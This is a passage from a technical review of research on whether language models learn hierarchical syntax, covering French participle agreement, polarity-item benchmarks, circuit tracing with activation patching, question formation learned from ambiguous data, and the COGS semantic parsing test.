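- the last word marked for number (60.3%)
- the number that occurs most often in the words so far (70.0%)

Among language models trained on French Wikipedia, LSTMs scored 80.8% and Transformers 93.5%. The last-noun rule scored higher than the LSTMs. A model that solved only the items this rule gets right, and guessed on the rest, would score 94.3%, slightly more than the Transformers. The Transformers' overall score is therefore no evidence that they had learned anything about objects.

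Li and colleagues then grouped the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer. They also tested the models on the same sentences with the words before the participle shuffled.

| Rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTMs | Transformers | Transformers, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
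| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

A model that followed any of the four rules would score zero on the sentences where all four fail. The Transformers scored 74% on these sentences, and only 33% once the words were shuffled, so they were using word order in some way the four rules do not capture. Familiar word combinations explain little of their success, since their overall accuracy fell by only about one point when Li and colleagues replaced words to make the sentences nonsensical. Surface cues still affected the Transformers, whose error rate rose from 1% in the easiest group to 26% in the hardest. They were also much more accurate on singular participles (98.9%) than on plural ones (83.5%), and the singular is more frequent.

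The 74% does not establish a hierarchical rule either. One example is "le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the number of offers that the director has accepted), where all four rules wrongly predict a singular participle. But a model could get it right by making the participle agree with the noun just before "que", which is also a word-order rule. Li and colleagues mention such a rule as a possibility but did not score it. Their test rules out the shortcuts they listed, but a model may have found others.

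### Polarity items and the n-gram baseline

A researcher can use a weak model to find the easy items instead of listing rules by hand. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. Any item this model gets right can be solved without knowledge of phrase structure. The test covers negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts, most often under negation. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is acceptable, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not, at least in standard English.

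BLiMP has 7,000 pairs for negative polarity items, but all of them concern "ever". Güven and colleagues instead started from real sentences, mostly from collections annotated for grammatical structure. A program found the polarity items and the words that allow them, then usually deleted the negation or replaced it with a positive counterpart. This produced 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. They tested twelve multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the small single-language Goldfish models.

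| Model | Pairs the 5-gram model gets right | Pairs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 MB of training text | 93.5% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| Mean of the twelve multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% |

Güven and colleagues found that, in every model family, whether a 5-gram model solved a pair predicted a language model's errors better than any other factor they examined. Language models were less accurate on the pairs that the 5-gram model failed, but this gap narrowed with size in each family, from 13.1 points in the smallest Gemma to 2.8 in the largest. The 5-gram model solved about two thirds of the pairs, so a model that solved the same pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 83%. The multilingual models are not doing this, since they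 average 88% on the pairs that the 5-gram model fails, where guessing would give about 50%.

The overall scores of some small models hide failures on the pairs that the 5-gram model does not solve. The 100 MB Goldfish model for Dutch scored 66.6% on all the Dutch pairs, with 82.2% on those that the 5-gram model solves and 43.1% on the others, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The corresponding Turkish model scored 81.4% and 50.8%. Averaged over all the languages, the Goldfish models of this size scored 86.5%.

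Distance could produce much of the correlation by itself, because pairs become harder for every model, including the 5-gram model, as more words separate the polarity item from its negation. The gap therefore need not mean that the larger models rely on short word sequences. The averages are also imprecise, because each language counts equally and some have very few pairs. The 5-gram model failed on just one Hungarian pair, so every model's score for Hungarian in that column is either 0% or 100%.

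A more serious limitation is that the pairs the 5-gram model fails may not require structure. The rule "'anymore' needs a negative word somewhere in the sentence" ignores phrases altogether, but it would solve most pairs made by removing a negation, at any distance. The real condition depends on where the negation is. In "The man who did not call ever drinks milk", the negation is inside a relative clause and does not make "ever" acceptable. None of the methods Güven and colleagues used to build pairs moves a negation from a place where it makes such a word acceptable to a place where it does not. A model could therefore score high on BLiMPPI by using a shortcut that the 5-gram baseline cannot detect.

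Agreement is somewhat easier than polarity for current models. MultiBLiMP contains over 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages. In the 28 languages it shares with BLiMPPI, six models averaged 94.4% on MultiBLiMP and 89.7% on BLiMPPI. The difference was negligible for the larger Gemma, the strongest model, but reached 11 points for a model with little training outside English. Güven and colleagues suggest that a model needs more exposure to a language to learn polarity items, which are much rarer than verbs.

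### Tracing agreement inside the model

Test scores don't show how a model arrives at a verb form, so researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces the computation in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In both English and Spanish, one attention head passes on a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural, and a small set of neurons in the last layers reads it. Components that jointly carry out such a computation are called a circuit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of shared circuits in a case study of English and Chinese.

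Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models from five families. Their prompts all have the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:", followed by a pronoun and the verb, in the language under test. In Spanish, "yo" (I) calls for "meto" (put) and "tú" (you) calls for "metes". The two forms share the token "met", so the model only has to predict the ending. The method, activation patching, has three steps:

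1. Run the model on the "yo" prompt and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the "tú" prompt, where it should prefer the ending "es".
3. Repeat the "tú" run with the output of one head replaced by the stored output from the "yo" run, and measure how far the preference shifts towards "o".

Let Δ be the model's raw score for the ending "o" minus its score for "es". The effect of the head is then

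recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_tú) / (Δ_yo − Δ_tú)

If Δ is 3 with "yo", −5 with "tú" and −3 after patching one head, the recovery is (−3 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.25, so that head alone restores a quarter of the difference. Repeating this for every head gives a grid that shows which heads matter. Gidi and colleagues correlated the grids of different languages within the same model.

Among languages that mark person and number on the verb, the correlation between two languages' grids averaged 0.59. The average for each contrast ranged from about 0.50 between "they" and "we" to 0.69 between "I" and "you". At 0.59, one language's grid accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's, so the circuits overlap but are far from identical. On a looser measure that also works for languages without such endings, Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish resembled the first group much less, and English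 fell in between. In all six models, the English grid was closer to those of the conjugating languages when the verb needed an "-s" than when it did not. This is good evidence that the overlap is related to agreement and is not just a set of heads that matter for every prediction.

Patching is stronger evidence than probing because it shows that a head affects the output, not only that information is present. It also shows that particular heads carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb's ending, and that some of these heads do this in several languages. A model that had merely memorised verb forms separately for each language would be unlikely to show this pattern.

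This result does not show that the heads find the subject by its place in the sentence structure. In every prompt the pronoun stands directly before the verb, so the subject is also the nearest candidate. A head that copied the number of the most recent noun or pronoun would produce the same grid. Separating the two rules would require patching on sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to ordinary sentences. They also analysed only prompts that the models completed correctly, and only attention heads, although other parts of the network may matter too.

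They also report a similarity of about 0.93 in where the shared heads direct their attention, but that figure is less impressive than it seems. Each head's profile consists of the shares of attention going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. In conjugating languages, "everything else" receives about 69% on average, so profiles will often look alike even when the heads behave differently.

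*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) located the units in seven open-weight models that respond most to each of 67 English phenomena, and confirmed that the models' performance depends on them. Subject-verb agreement ("the keys are"), agreement of reflexive pronouns ("the girls saw themselves") and agreement between determiner and noun ("these keys") used overlapping sets of units. Agreement therefore seems to be one kind of operation in these models. But a determiner is usually right next to its noun, so the shared units could be matching two words for number while some other mechanism selects the words.

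In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) identified components involved in syntax and showed that manipulating these components raised the models' scores on acceptability tests. Some of the original errors must therefore have come from how strongly the models used the components, rather than from lacking them entirely.

### What a preference measures

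Sceptics object that a language model's probabilities estimate what people are likely to write, which is not the same as what is grammatical. Minimal pairs answer this objection only in part. Imagine a writer who first chooses a message m and then words it as a sentence s. If both sentences in a pair express the same message, how often people want to express it drops out of the comparison:

P(s₁) / P(s₂) = P(s₁ | m) / P(s₂ | m)

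Ideally, the two sentences in a minimal pair have the same meaning and differ only in grammatical form. "The keys to the cabinet are here" and the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is here" come close to this ideal. Polarity pairs do not, because removing "not" from "She does not drink milk anymore" changes the meaning as well as the grammar. A model might prefer the original partly because its content is more usual, so the 88% score on the harder polarity pairs is more difficult to interpret than a similar score on agreement.

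In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) raise a broader objection based on the distinction between competence and performance. They argue that linguists designed their traditional tests to reveal human competence, and that language models, which learn differently, do not have competence in the human sense. Models and people can produce similar sentences through different processes, just as birds and aeroplanes fly by different means. Callegari and Simonsen accept the tests as measures of what a model does, but not as evidence of linguistic knowledge like a human speaker's.

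The French results support the part of this argument about processes. The last-noun rule gets 88.6% of participles right without representing an object, so a high score alone cannot identify the mechanism behind it. The part about competence is harder to assess, because it partly assumes what is in dispute. If human-like competence requires a human way of learning, no result from a language model could count as evidence of it, however the model worked inside. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a model uses a shortcut without deciding whether it has competence in the linguist's sense.

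## Question formation and tense inflection learned from ambiguous examples

A model that passes a minimal-pair test may have been trained on thousands of similar sentences, so its score does not show which rule it would have learned without them. To test this, researchers train small networks from scratch on ambiguous data made of artificial sentences. Most of this work uses McCoy, Frank and Linzen's versions of two tasks, question formation and tense inflection.

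The first results clearly indicated that Transformers learn the linear rule. Later studies found that the rule they learn depends on how long they are trained, which words they have to predict and which other sentences the training data contain.

### The two tasks

In question formation, the model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "don't" to the front. In tense inflection, it puts a past-tense sentence into the present, where the verb has to be singular or plural. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate both tasks with these sentences:

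| Input | Output of the linear rule | Output of the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. |
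| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

For questions, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For tense, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject.

The training set for question formation has 100,000 examples. In about half, the model receives a statement followed by a marker that means it should output the matching question. The subjects of these statements never contain a relative clause, so the first auxiliary is always the main auxiliary. In the other half, a different marker means the model should repeat the statement unchanged, and the subject may contain a relative clause. The training set therefore includes statements like the one about the unicorn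 who doesn't sing, but not the matching questions.

In the test, the model turns 10,000 such statements into questions. Models trained this way seldom get the whole question right, so researchers usually score only its first word. Because the two auxiliaries in a test sentence always differ, the first word shows which one the model moved. The hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%, while a random choice among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" scores 25%. In the tense task, researchers check whether the main verb is correctly singular or plural, so guessing scores 50%.

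The question task comes from a debate about how children learn to form questions. Noam Chomsky argued that children correctly form questions of the second kind in the table despite hardly ever hearing them, so they must already have a preference for structure. Experiments by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children do follow the hierarchical rule, but other linguists dispute how rare such questions are (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025, *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*).

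### Linear rules, until pretraining

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained sequence-to-sequence Transformers, in which one part of the network reads the statement and another writes the output. Each had three layers, and training ended when accuracy on held-out sentences stopped improving. All the models did well on sentences like those in their training data. On the test questions, the Transformers' median first-word accuracy over ten runs was 0.03%, with almost no difference between seeds, while one type of recurrent network reached a median of 32.9%.

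The Transformers also failed on tense inflection and two other tasks. When negating sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they put "not" in the first clause, though it belongs in the second. In "The boy by the king sees himself", they usually took "himself" to mean the king instead of the boy. Petty and Frank concluded that Transformers score well on grammar tests mainly because of massive training sets, not because of a useful bias in the architecture.

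Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, tested the other half of that conclusion. They took four Transformers already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuned them on ambiguous questions. Afterwards, T5 moved the right auxiliary in 87% of English test sentences, BART in 96%, the multilingual mT5 in 99% and the multilingual mBART in 59%. A Transformer trained from scratch did so in 7%.

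The results were similar in German and for passives. To form a passive, the linear rule moves the second noun phrase to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the object. The linear rule turns "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" into "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". All four pretrained models moved the correct noun in at least 80% of cases. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, the same architectures relied mainly on word order again, so size alone does not explain the difference.

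Pretraining can therefore supply the preference. However, the pretraining text may well include questions with a relative clause in the subject, which are direct evidence for the hierarchical rule. The experiment shows that a Transformer can learn the rule from ordinary text and apply it to a new task, but it does not measure what a Transformer prefers without such text. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) summarises work showing that models learn the hierarchical preference more readily if they are trained first on child-directed speech.

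### The hierarchical rule can arrive late

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, challenged the finding that Transformers trained from scratch fail on these tasks. They trained causal models for 300,000 steps, far beyond the point where in-distribution accuracy levels off, with ten seeds for each number of layers. Average accuracy on the test questions for the best-performing depth rose from under 40%, at the point where the earlier studies would have stopped, to just under 90% by the end of training. On tense inflection, it rose from under 50% to just under 80%.

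Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. The name comes from "grokking", which other researchers had observed in small networks that fitted a set of arithmetic problems perfectly but began to solve new ones only much later. In structural grokking, the model already handles new sentences of the familiar kind, but its treatment of unfamiliar structures changes late in training. Researchers usually stop training at the best validation score, which cannot reveal this change because the validation sentences are as ambiguous as the training sentences. The same practice hid BERT's progress on HANS, which continued after the model's MNLI score had stopped rising.

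Depth mattered too. Models with an intermediate number of layers usually passed 80%, while the shallowest and deepest models (two and ten layers) rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate each network's internal computation. The networks of the best depth were the most tree-like. Yet in every network, including those that failed the test, the best-fitting trees came close to the correct parses, so a model can evidently group words roughly as a linguist would and still move the wrong verb.

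### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Murty and colleagues blamed early stopping for the earlier failures, but they had also changed the training objective. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, separated the two. Take the first sentence in the table. The statement and its marker make up tokens 1 to 11, and the question makes up tokens 12 to 21. A language model learns to predict all of them, each from those before it, while a sequence-to-sequence model learns to predict only the question:

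loss (language model) = −Σᵢ₌₂²¹ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

loss (sequence-to-sequence) = −Σᵢ₌₁₂²¹ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

They compared these and three other objectives on five tasks, with long training and five seeds each. The first of the three keeps the causal network but computes the loss only on the output, the second has the model choose the right auxiliary from a list, and the third has it fill in blanks. Nearly all the models reached about 100% in distribution, but only language modelling generalised well on every task, averaging about 76% on both English questions and tense. The best alternative for questions was the causal network with the output-only loss. With twelve layers it averaged 60%, and three of its five runs were perfect, so predicting the statement makes success more likely but is not necessary.

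Yedetore and Kim (2024) provide a likely reason in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*. They removed all plural nouns and auxiliaries from the data, so verbs no longer had to agree with anything. The questions were as ambiguous as before, but eight of ten language models now followed the linear rule completely, and the other two reached only 43% and 67%.

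This suggests that the models learn about phrases from agreement in the statements. In "My vultures that our peacock hasn't applauded haven't read", from the data of Mueller and colleagues, a language model must make the second verb agree with "vultures" to predict "haven't" rather than "hasn't", although "peacock" is nearer. A sequence-to-sequence model can instead copy the verb from the statement it receives. The question data are ambiguous about how to form questions, but the statements contain indirect evidence that verbs depend on phrases. We therefore can't conclude from the 76% that Transformers favour hierarchical rules whatever the data.

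Ahuja and colleagues also found that both rules can coexist in one network. They took a language model that scored 30% on the test questions after 15,000 training steps and switched off some of its attention heads, without changing any other weights. With one selection of heads, the model scored 100% on the test questions. With another, it scored zero on them and 100% in distribution, as the linear rule does.

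The researchers used 1% of the test set to make the first selection, so the selection itself might have created the rule. But the same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so most of the rule must have come from the trained network. Both parts remained at the end of training, even when the whole model followed the hierarchical rule. The linear part disappeared only when the researchers trained on 10,000 additional examples that contradicted the linear rule. They found neither part in models with a single head per layer, although these models averaged about 70%. Two competing groups of heads therefore cannot be the only way to produce the behaviour.

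### Simplicity against fit

Why should predicting every word favour the hierarchical rule? Ahuja and colleagues propose that, for sufficiently varied text, a grammar with phrases is the simplest good description. They test this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a grammar G after seeing data D:

p(G | D) ∝ p(G) · p(D | G)

The prior p(G) is higher for simpler grammars, and the likelihood p(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the data better. A grammar here is a list of rewriting rules with probabilities. In a tree grammar, a symbol can expand into two phrases, as when a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In a regular grammar, each rule produces one word and moves to the next symbol, so the sentence grows from left to right. The researchers wrote a tree grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and a regular grammar in which verbs agree with the nearest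 noun.

They calculate the prior by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices needed to write the grammar down:

p(G) = p(|V|) · Πₖ [ p(Pₖ) · p(θₖ) · Πᵢ p(Rₖᵢ) ]

|V| is the number of symbols that stand for phrases or positions, Pₖ is the number of rules for the k-th symbol, θₖ are the probabilities of those rules, and Rₖᵢ is what the i-th of them produces. The first factor is ½ to the power of |V|, so each additional symbol halves it. The large tree grammar has 25 symbols and 38 rules, and the large regular grammar has 41 and 63. The 16 extra symbols alone make the first factor 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times smaller. A tree grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it before or after the verb, while a regular grammar has to spell it out separately for each position.

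The training data contain only sentence types that both grammars generate. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The table gives logarithms of the probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied, so the grammar with the total closest to zero is the most probable. The table includes two extreme grammars, one that lists every sentence type and one that lets any category follow any other.

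| Grammar | 120 types: prior | 120 types: likelihood | 120 types: total | 12 types: prior | 12 types: likelihood | 12 types: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 types, the regular grammar fits the data better by 23, but the tree grammar's prior is better by 252, so the tree grammar scores better overall by 229. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any order scores best, because the data have too little variety for a more complex grammar's better fit to outweigh its worse prior. Transformers trained on the two sets showed the same pattern. Those trained on 120 types produced the hierarchical verb form nearly every time, and those trained on 12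 types did so about half the time.

The researchers' regular grammar might have been poorly written, so they ran a search that merges symbols whenever this improves the total. On the larger set, the search cut the tree grammar's lead from 229 to 67 but did not reverse it. The result also held for all 49 settings of the prior they tried.

The link to Transformers is weaker, since it rests on a correlation across two datasets in one simple agreement task. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the networks compute anything like these probabilities. One dataset also has ten times as many sentence types as the other, so variety might affect the networks directly, without any trade-off between simplicity and fit. Qin and colleagues add that the account does not explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late, or why they never learn it with some random seeds.

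### Centre-embedded sentences

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of the training data by changing only which statements the models had to repeat and keeping the questions the same. They compared sets with no statements, with only centre-embedded statements ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), and with only right-branching statements, where any relative clause follows the main verb ("My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait"). In each condition, they trained causal Transformers for 300,000 steps with the same 50 seeds.

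Every run performed perfectly on in-distribution data. Without centre-embedded statements, no model learned the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 seeds, whether or not it had right-branching statements to copy. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that the verb stands next to its subject in a right-branching sentence, so a model can predict the verb from neighbouring words, but a relative clause of varying length between subject and verb makes such short-range rules inefficient.

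Models trained without any centre-embedded statements followed neither the linear nor the hierarchical rule on the test sentences, which were of a type they had not seen in training. Their accuracy was about 25%, the level of random choice, whereas the linear rule would score zero. When 1% of the statements were centre-embedded and 99% right-branching, the models consistently scored zero, so a few centre-embedded sentences were enough to make them apply the linear rule to such sentences. Adding just 1% of right-branching statements to an otherwise centre-embedded set made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

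For tense, training examples can contain centre embedding and remain ambiguous if the nouns agree in number, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". Qin and colleagues varied the share of such sentences from 5% to 95%. The rest had a prepositional phrase in the subject, such as "The keys to the cabinets are here". At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences with prepositional phrases and near chance on those with relative clauses. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds succeeded on both, so training on relative clauses had also helped the models with prepositional phrases.

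Relative clauses favoured the hierarchical tense rule more strongly when both verbs in the sentence had the same subject, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", than when each verb had its own, as in "The keys that the bear uses are on the table". For questions, the two kinds worked equally well.

In all these tense examples, the subject is also the first noun. A model that made the main verb agree with the first noun would therefore appear hierarchical while using a rule about word order. High accuracy on this task rules out the nearest-noun rule but does not by itself show that the model finds the subject through the phrase structure. The question task mostly avoids this problem.

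### Runs that never settle

With mixed statements, runs that differed only in their seed diverged widely. Many also changed their behaviour again and again during training. To measure this, Qin and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on the test questions every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

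|T| is the number of checkpoints compared with the one before. Suppose a model's accuracy at five checkpoints is 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. The four changes are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so

TV = (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55

A model that climbs from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05 has the same start and finish, but its total variation is only 0.05. A model that stays at zero or at 100% has a total variation of zero.

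Across five mixtures of statements, with 50 seeds for each, the stable runs all ended near 0% or near 100%. Runs with higher total variation tended to end in between. The mixture affected how many runs stabilised and which rule they learned. When one kind of statement dominated, most runs learned the corresponding rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, the stable runs split into two clusters, one for each rule. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were smooth and nearly identical for all seeds, so they did not reveal these differences.

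The hundred BERT runs on HANS had also fallen into two groups, but researchers had looked only at the finished models. Qin and colleagues add that an unstable run has no settled rule. If its accuracy swings between 30% and 90%, the published figure depends on when training stopped. An average over seeds can also mislead, because a mean of 76% might come from ten runs that all score 76%, or from a group in which most follow one rule, a few follow the other and some are still changing.

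These results also suggest why structural grokking occurs. On the original question data, all the models first fell to a score of zero, as the linear rule would predict, and many then began to improve. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the statements that favour each rule. When the data contain only one kind of statement, a model quickly adopts the corresponding rule and shows no late change.

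### Diversity and memorisation

A model can be stable without having found a general rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different syntax trees among centre-embedded statements, while keeping the number of statements at 50,000. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share a tree, so they count as one. For each level of diversity, they recorded the total variation and the share of runs that committed to a rule, meaning that they ended above 95% or below 5%.

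- With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the models did not commit to either rule.
- With about five to twenty trees, training was unstable.
- With fifty or more trees, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

The models in the first group had memorised. When the statements all had the same syntax tree, these models applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a very similar one, and their accuracy fell towards 25% as the trees became less similar. When the statements had five different trees, similarity no longer predicted accuracy.

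The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching and the researchers varied only the trees in the remaining 1%. In this case, high diversity led the models to adopt the linear rule. The complexity of the sentences (how many are centre-embedded) therefore determines which rule a model adopts, while their diversity determines whether it adopts a general rule at all. More variety can make models follow a shortcut more consistently if the varied examples do not also favour the structural rule.

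This suggests another explanation for the result of the Bayesian experiment, which is that its 12 sentence types may have been too few for any general rule to form. Both explanations predict that Transformers trained on those sentence types will show no preference. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need varied data for which a regular grammar still has the higher total.

### Training with meanings

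Children hear sentences in situations that help them work out their meaning, while all these models learned from words alone. Yedetore and Kim added a third exercise, in which the model translates statements into logical formulas. "The newt does sleep" becomes Sleep(ιx.Newt(x)), where "ιx.Newt(x)" stands for the newt in question. In sequence-to-sequence models with early stopping, this exercise raised the share of first words that followed the hierarchical rule from 5% to 60%, averaged over ten runs. With long training, language models learned the hierarchical rule sooner and varied less between seeds. Sequence-to-sequence models, which had stayed below 50% without meanings, mostly remained above 75% after the first 10,000 steps.

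The formulas might have revealed the answer, because in the original version the negation of the main clause comes first in the formula, just as the main auxiliary comes first in the question. Yedetore and Kim therefore replaced negation with tense and moved the main clause's tense marker to the end of the formula. The benefit remained, but it disappeared when the models only copied formulas, without seeing them paired with sentences, so additional material with a nested structure was not enough to produce it.

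In further experiments, the researchers replaced the translation with syntactic tasks. Language models that had to mark the main auxiliary soon generalised hierarchically with almost every seed. Marking the main verb did not help, and writing out the full bracketing of the sentence gave mixed results. The translation may therefore help language models because it forces them to distinguish the main auxiliary from the others. This does not explain the results for the sequence-to-sequence models, which still followed the linear rule with all three tasks, even though training with meanings had helped them.

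The formulas are complete and free of errors, unlike any child's experience. Yedetore and Kim describe them as an upper bound on what a child could work out from the situation. If children cannot form such representations before they learn the rule, the result has little bearing on how they learn it.

### Whole questions and new combinations

First-word accuracy is a lenient measure, because a model that starts with the right "does" may go on to repeat it, drop the other auxiliary or change a noun. DuSell and Cotterell measured the probability that a model gives to the complete correct question. Earlier studies typically found that 0% of complete questions were right, and DuSell and Cotterell's best model, a Transformer with an added memory suited to nested phrases, averaged 32%. Their ordinary Transformer tended to choose the first word by the hierarchical rule, yet its complete questions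 matched the linear rule more often. Studies that report that models "learned the hierarchical rule" because they chose the right first word have tested only one step of that rule.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, asked whether a much larger pretrained model can combine sentence transformations it has learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, on ten transformations and on eight combinations of two. One combination turns "The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot" into a passive and then into a question. The prompt names the transformations only by letters. The model produced exactly the right sentence in 96.4% of cases that required a single transformation, but in none that required a pair it had not seen together in training.

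That zero is less informative than it looks, because the model also scored 0% on pairs it had trained on when it had to produce both steps itself. The comparison is fairer when the prompt supplies the result of the first step. The model then scored 82.7% on familiar pairs and 4.9% on new ones. A version fine-tuned without intermediate results scored 74.4% and 8.5%. These large drops suggest that the model had learned the pairs partly as units. Chen and colleagues also report partial matches of 46% to 49% on new pairs without the first step, but these measure only how many words two sentences share. This is weak evidence about structure, since an output with the right words in the wrong order would count.

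The fine-tuning data were small, with about 500 examples for each combination, and retraining all of the model's weights gave poor results even on single transformations. A larger set of combinations might change the outcome. Unlike the question and tense tasks, the experiment has no linear rule that fits the examples equally well. It tests whether a model can reuse an operation it has learned, which requires more than choosing the right rule.

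### From 72 words to ordinary text

The clearest of these results come from very small languages. Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 72 words and sentences from a simple grammar, and they caution that their findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. Using such a small language makes the experiment possible, because nobody could remove every informative question from a web-sized corpus. It also removes many of the cues a model could use in ordinary text, such as which nouns usually go with which verbs.

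Ahuja and colleagues also trained their models for 300,000 steps of eight examples each, or 24 passes through the same 100,000 examples. Developers of large language models generally repeat most of their text far less. A late change that depends on repeated training on the same sentences might therefore take a different form in a large model, or not occur.

Ordinary text also contains examples that contradict the linear rules, and when Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 such examples, these were enough to remove the linear part of their network. Given this and the success of the pretrained models in 2022, a large model is unlikely to form simple English questions by moving the first auxiliary. The figures of five and fifty trees and of 1% centre embedding apply only to these grammars.

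The mechanism is easier to apply to pretrained language models than the exact numbers are. A whole English corpus contains far more than fifty sentence structures, but a particular construction may occur in only a few forms, and nearly all its examples may fit a simpler rule. If the small experiments are a guide, models trained with different seeds should disagree on such constructions, and a model's behaviour on them should keep changing after its overall loss has levelled off. Researchers could check this by testing rare constructions at many checkpoints in several pretraining runs of the same model.

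## Translating sentences into logical forms: familiar and new structures

Yedetore and Kim used logical formulas as an extra exercise that helped Transformers learn the hierarchical rule for questions. Other researchers test how well models translate sentences into such formulas, a task called semantic parsing. Each formula, or logical form, specifies who did what to whom. The task is stricter than choosing an auxiliary or a verb ending because one wrong participant makes the whole answer wrong.

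In the notation of COGS, the best-known test of this kind, "A cake on a table burned" becomes

cake(x₁) AND cake.nmod.on(x₁, x₄) AND table(x₄) AND burn.theme(x₅, x₁)

Here x₁ is a cake, x₄ is a table, and x₅ is an event of burning. The label "nmod" links a noun to a phrase that modifies it, and "theme" marks whatever the event happens to. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

### Known words and new structures

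In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained models on 24,155 examples, nearly all of them sentences from a small artificial grammar of English. They tested 21 types of generalisation, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen types require lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a role it did not have in training. The other three require structural generalisation, in which a known phrase appears in a new position or is nested more deeply than before.

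| Generalisation | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: new role for a word | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Structural: new position for a phrase | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Structural: deeper nesting | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

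The word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as a subject. But the training set has many other sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, so the model only has to put "hedgehog" in the object's place. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates. The training set has no such template for "The cake on the table burned", because its prepositional phrases modify only objects.

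A Transformer trained from scratch scored 96% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 35% on the generalisation set. On that set, it averaged about 41% on the lexical types and 0% on the structural ones. When Kim and Linzen provided a hundred training examples of each critical word instead of one, the overall score rose to 63%, but the structural score stayed at 0%.

If L is the average accuracy on the lexical types and S the average on the structural types, the overall score is

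(18 × L + 3 × S) / 21

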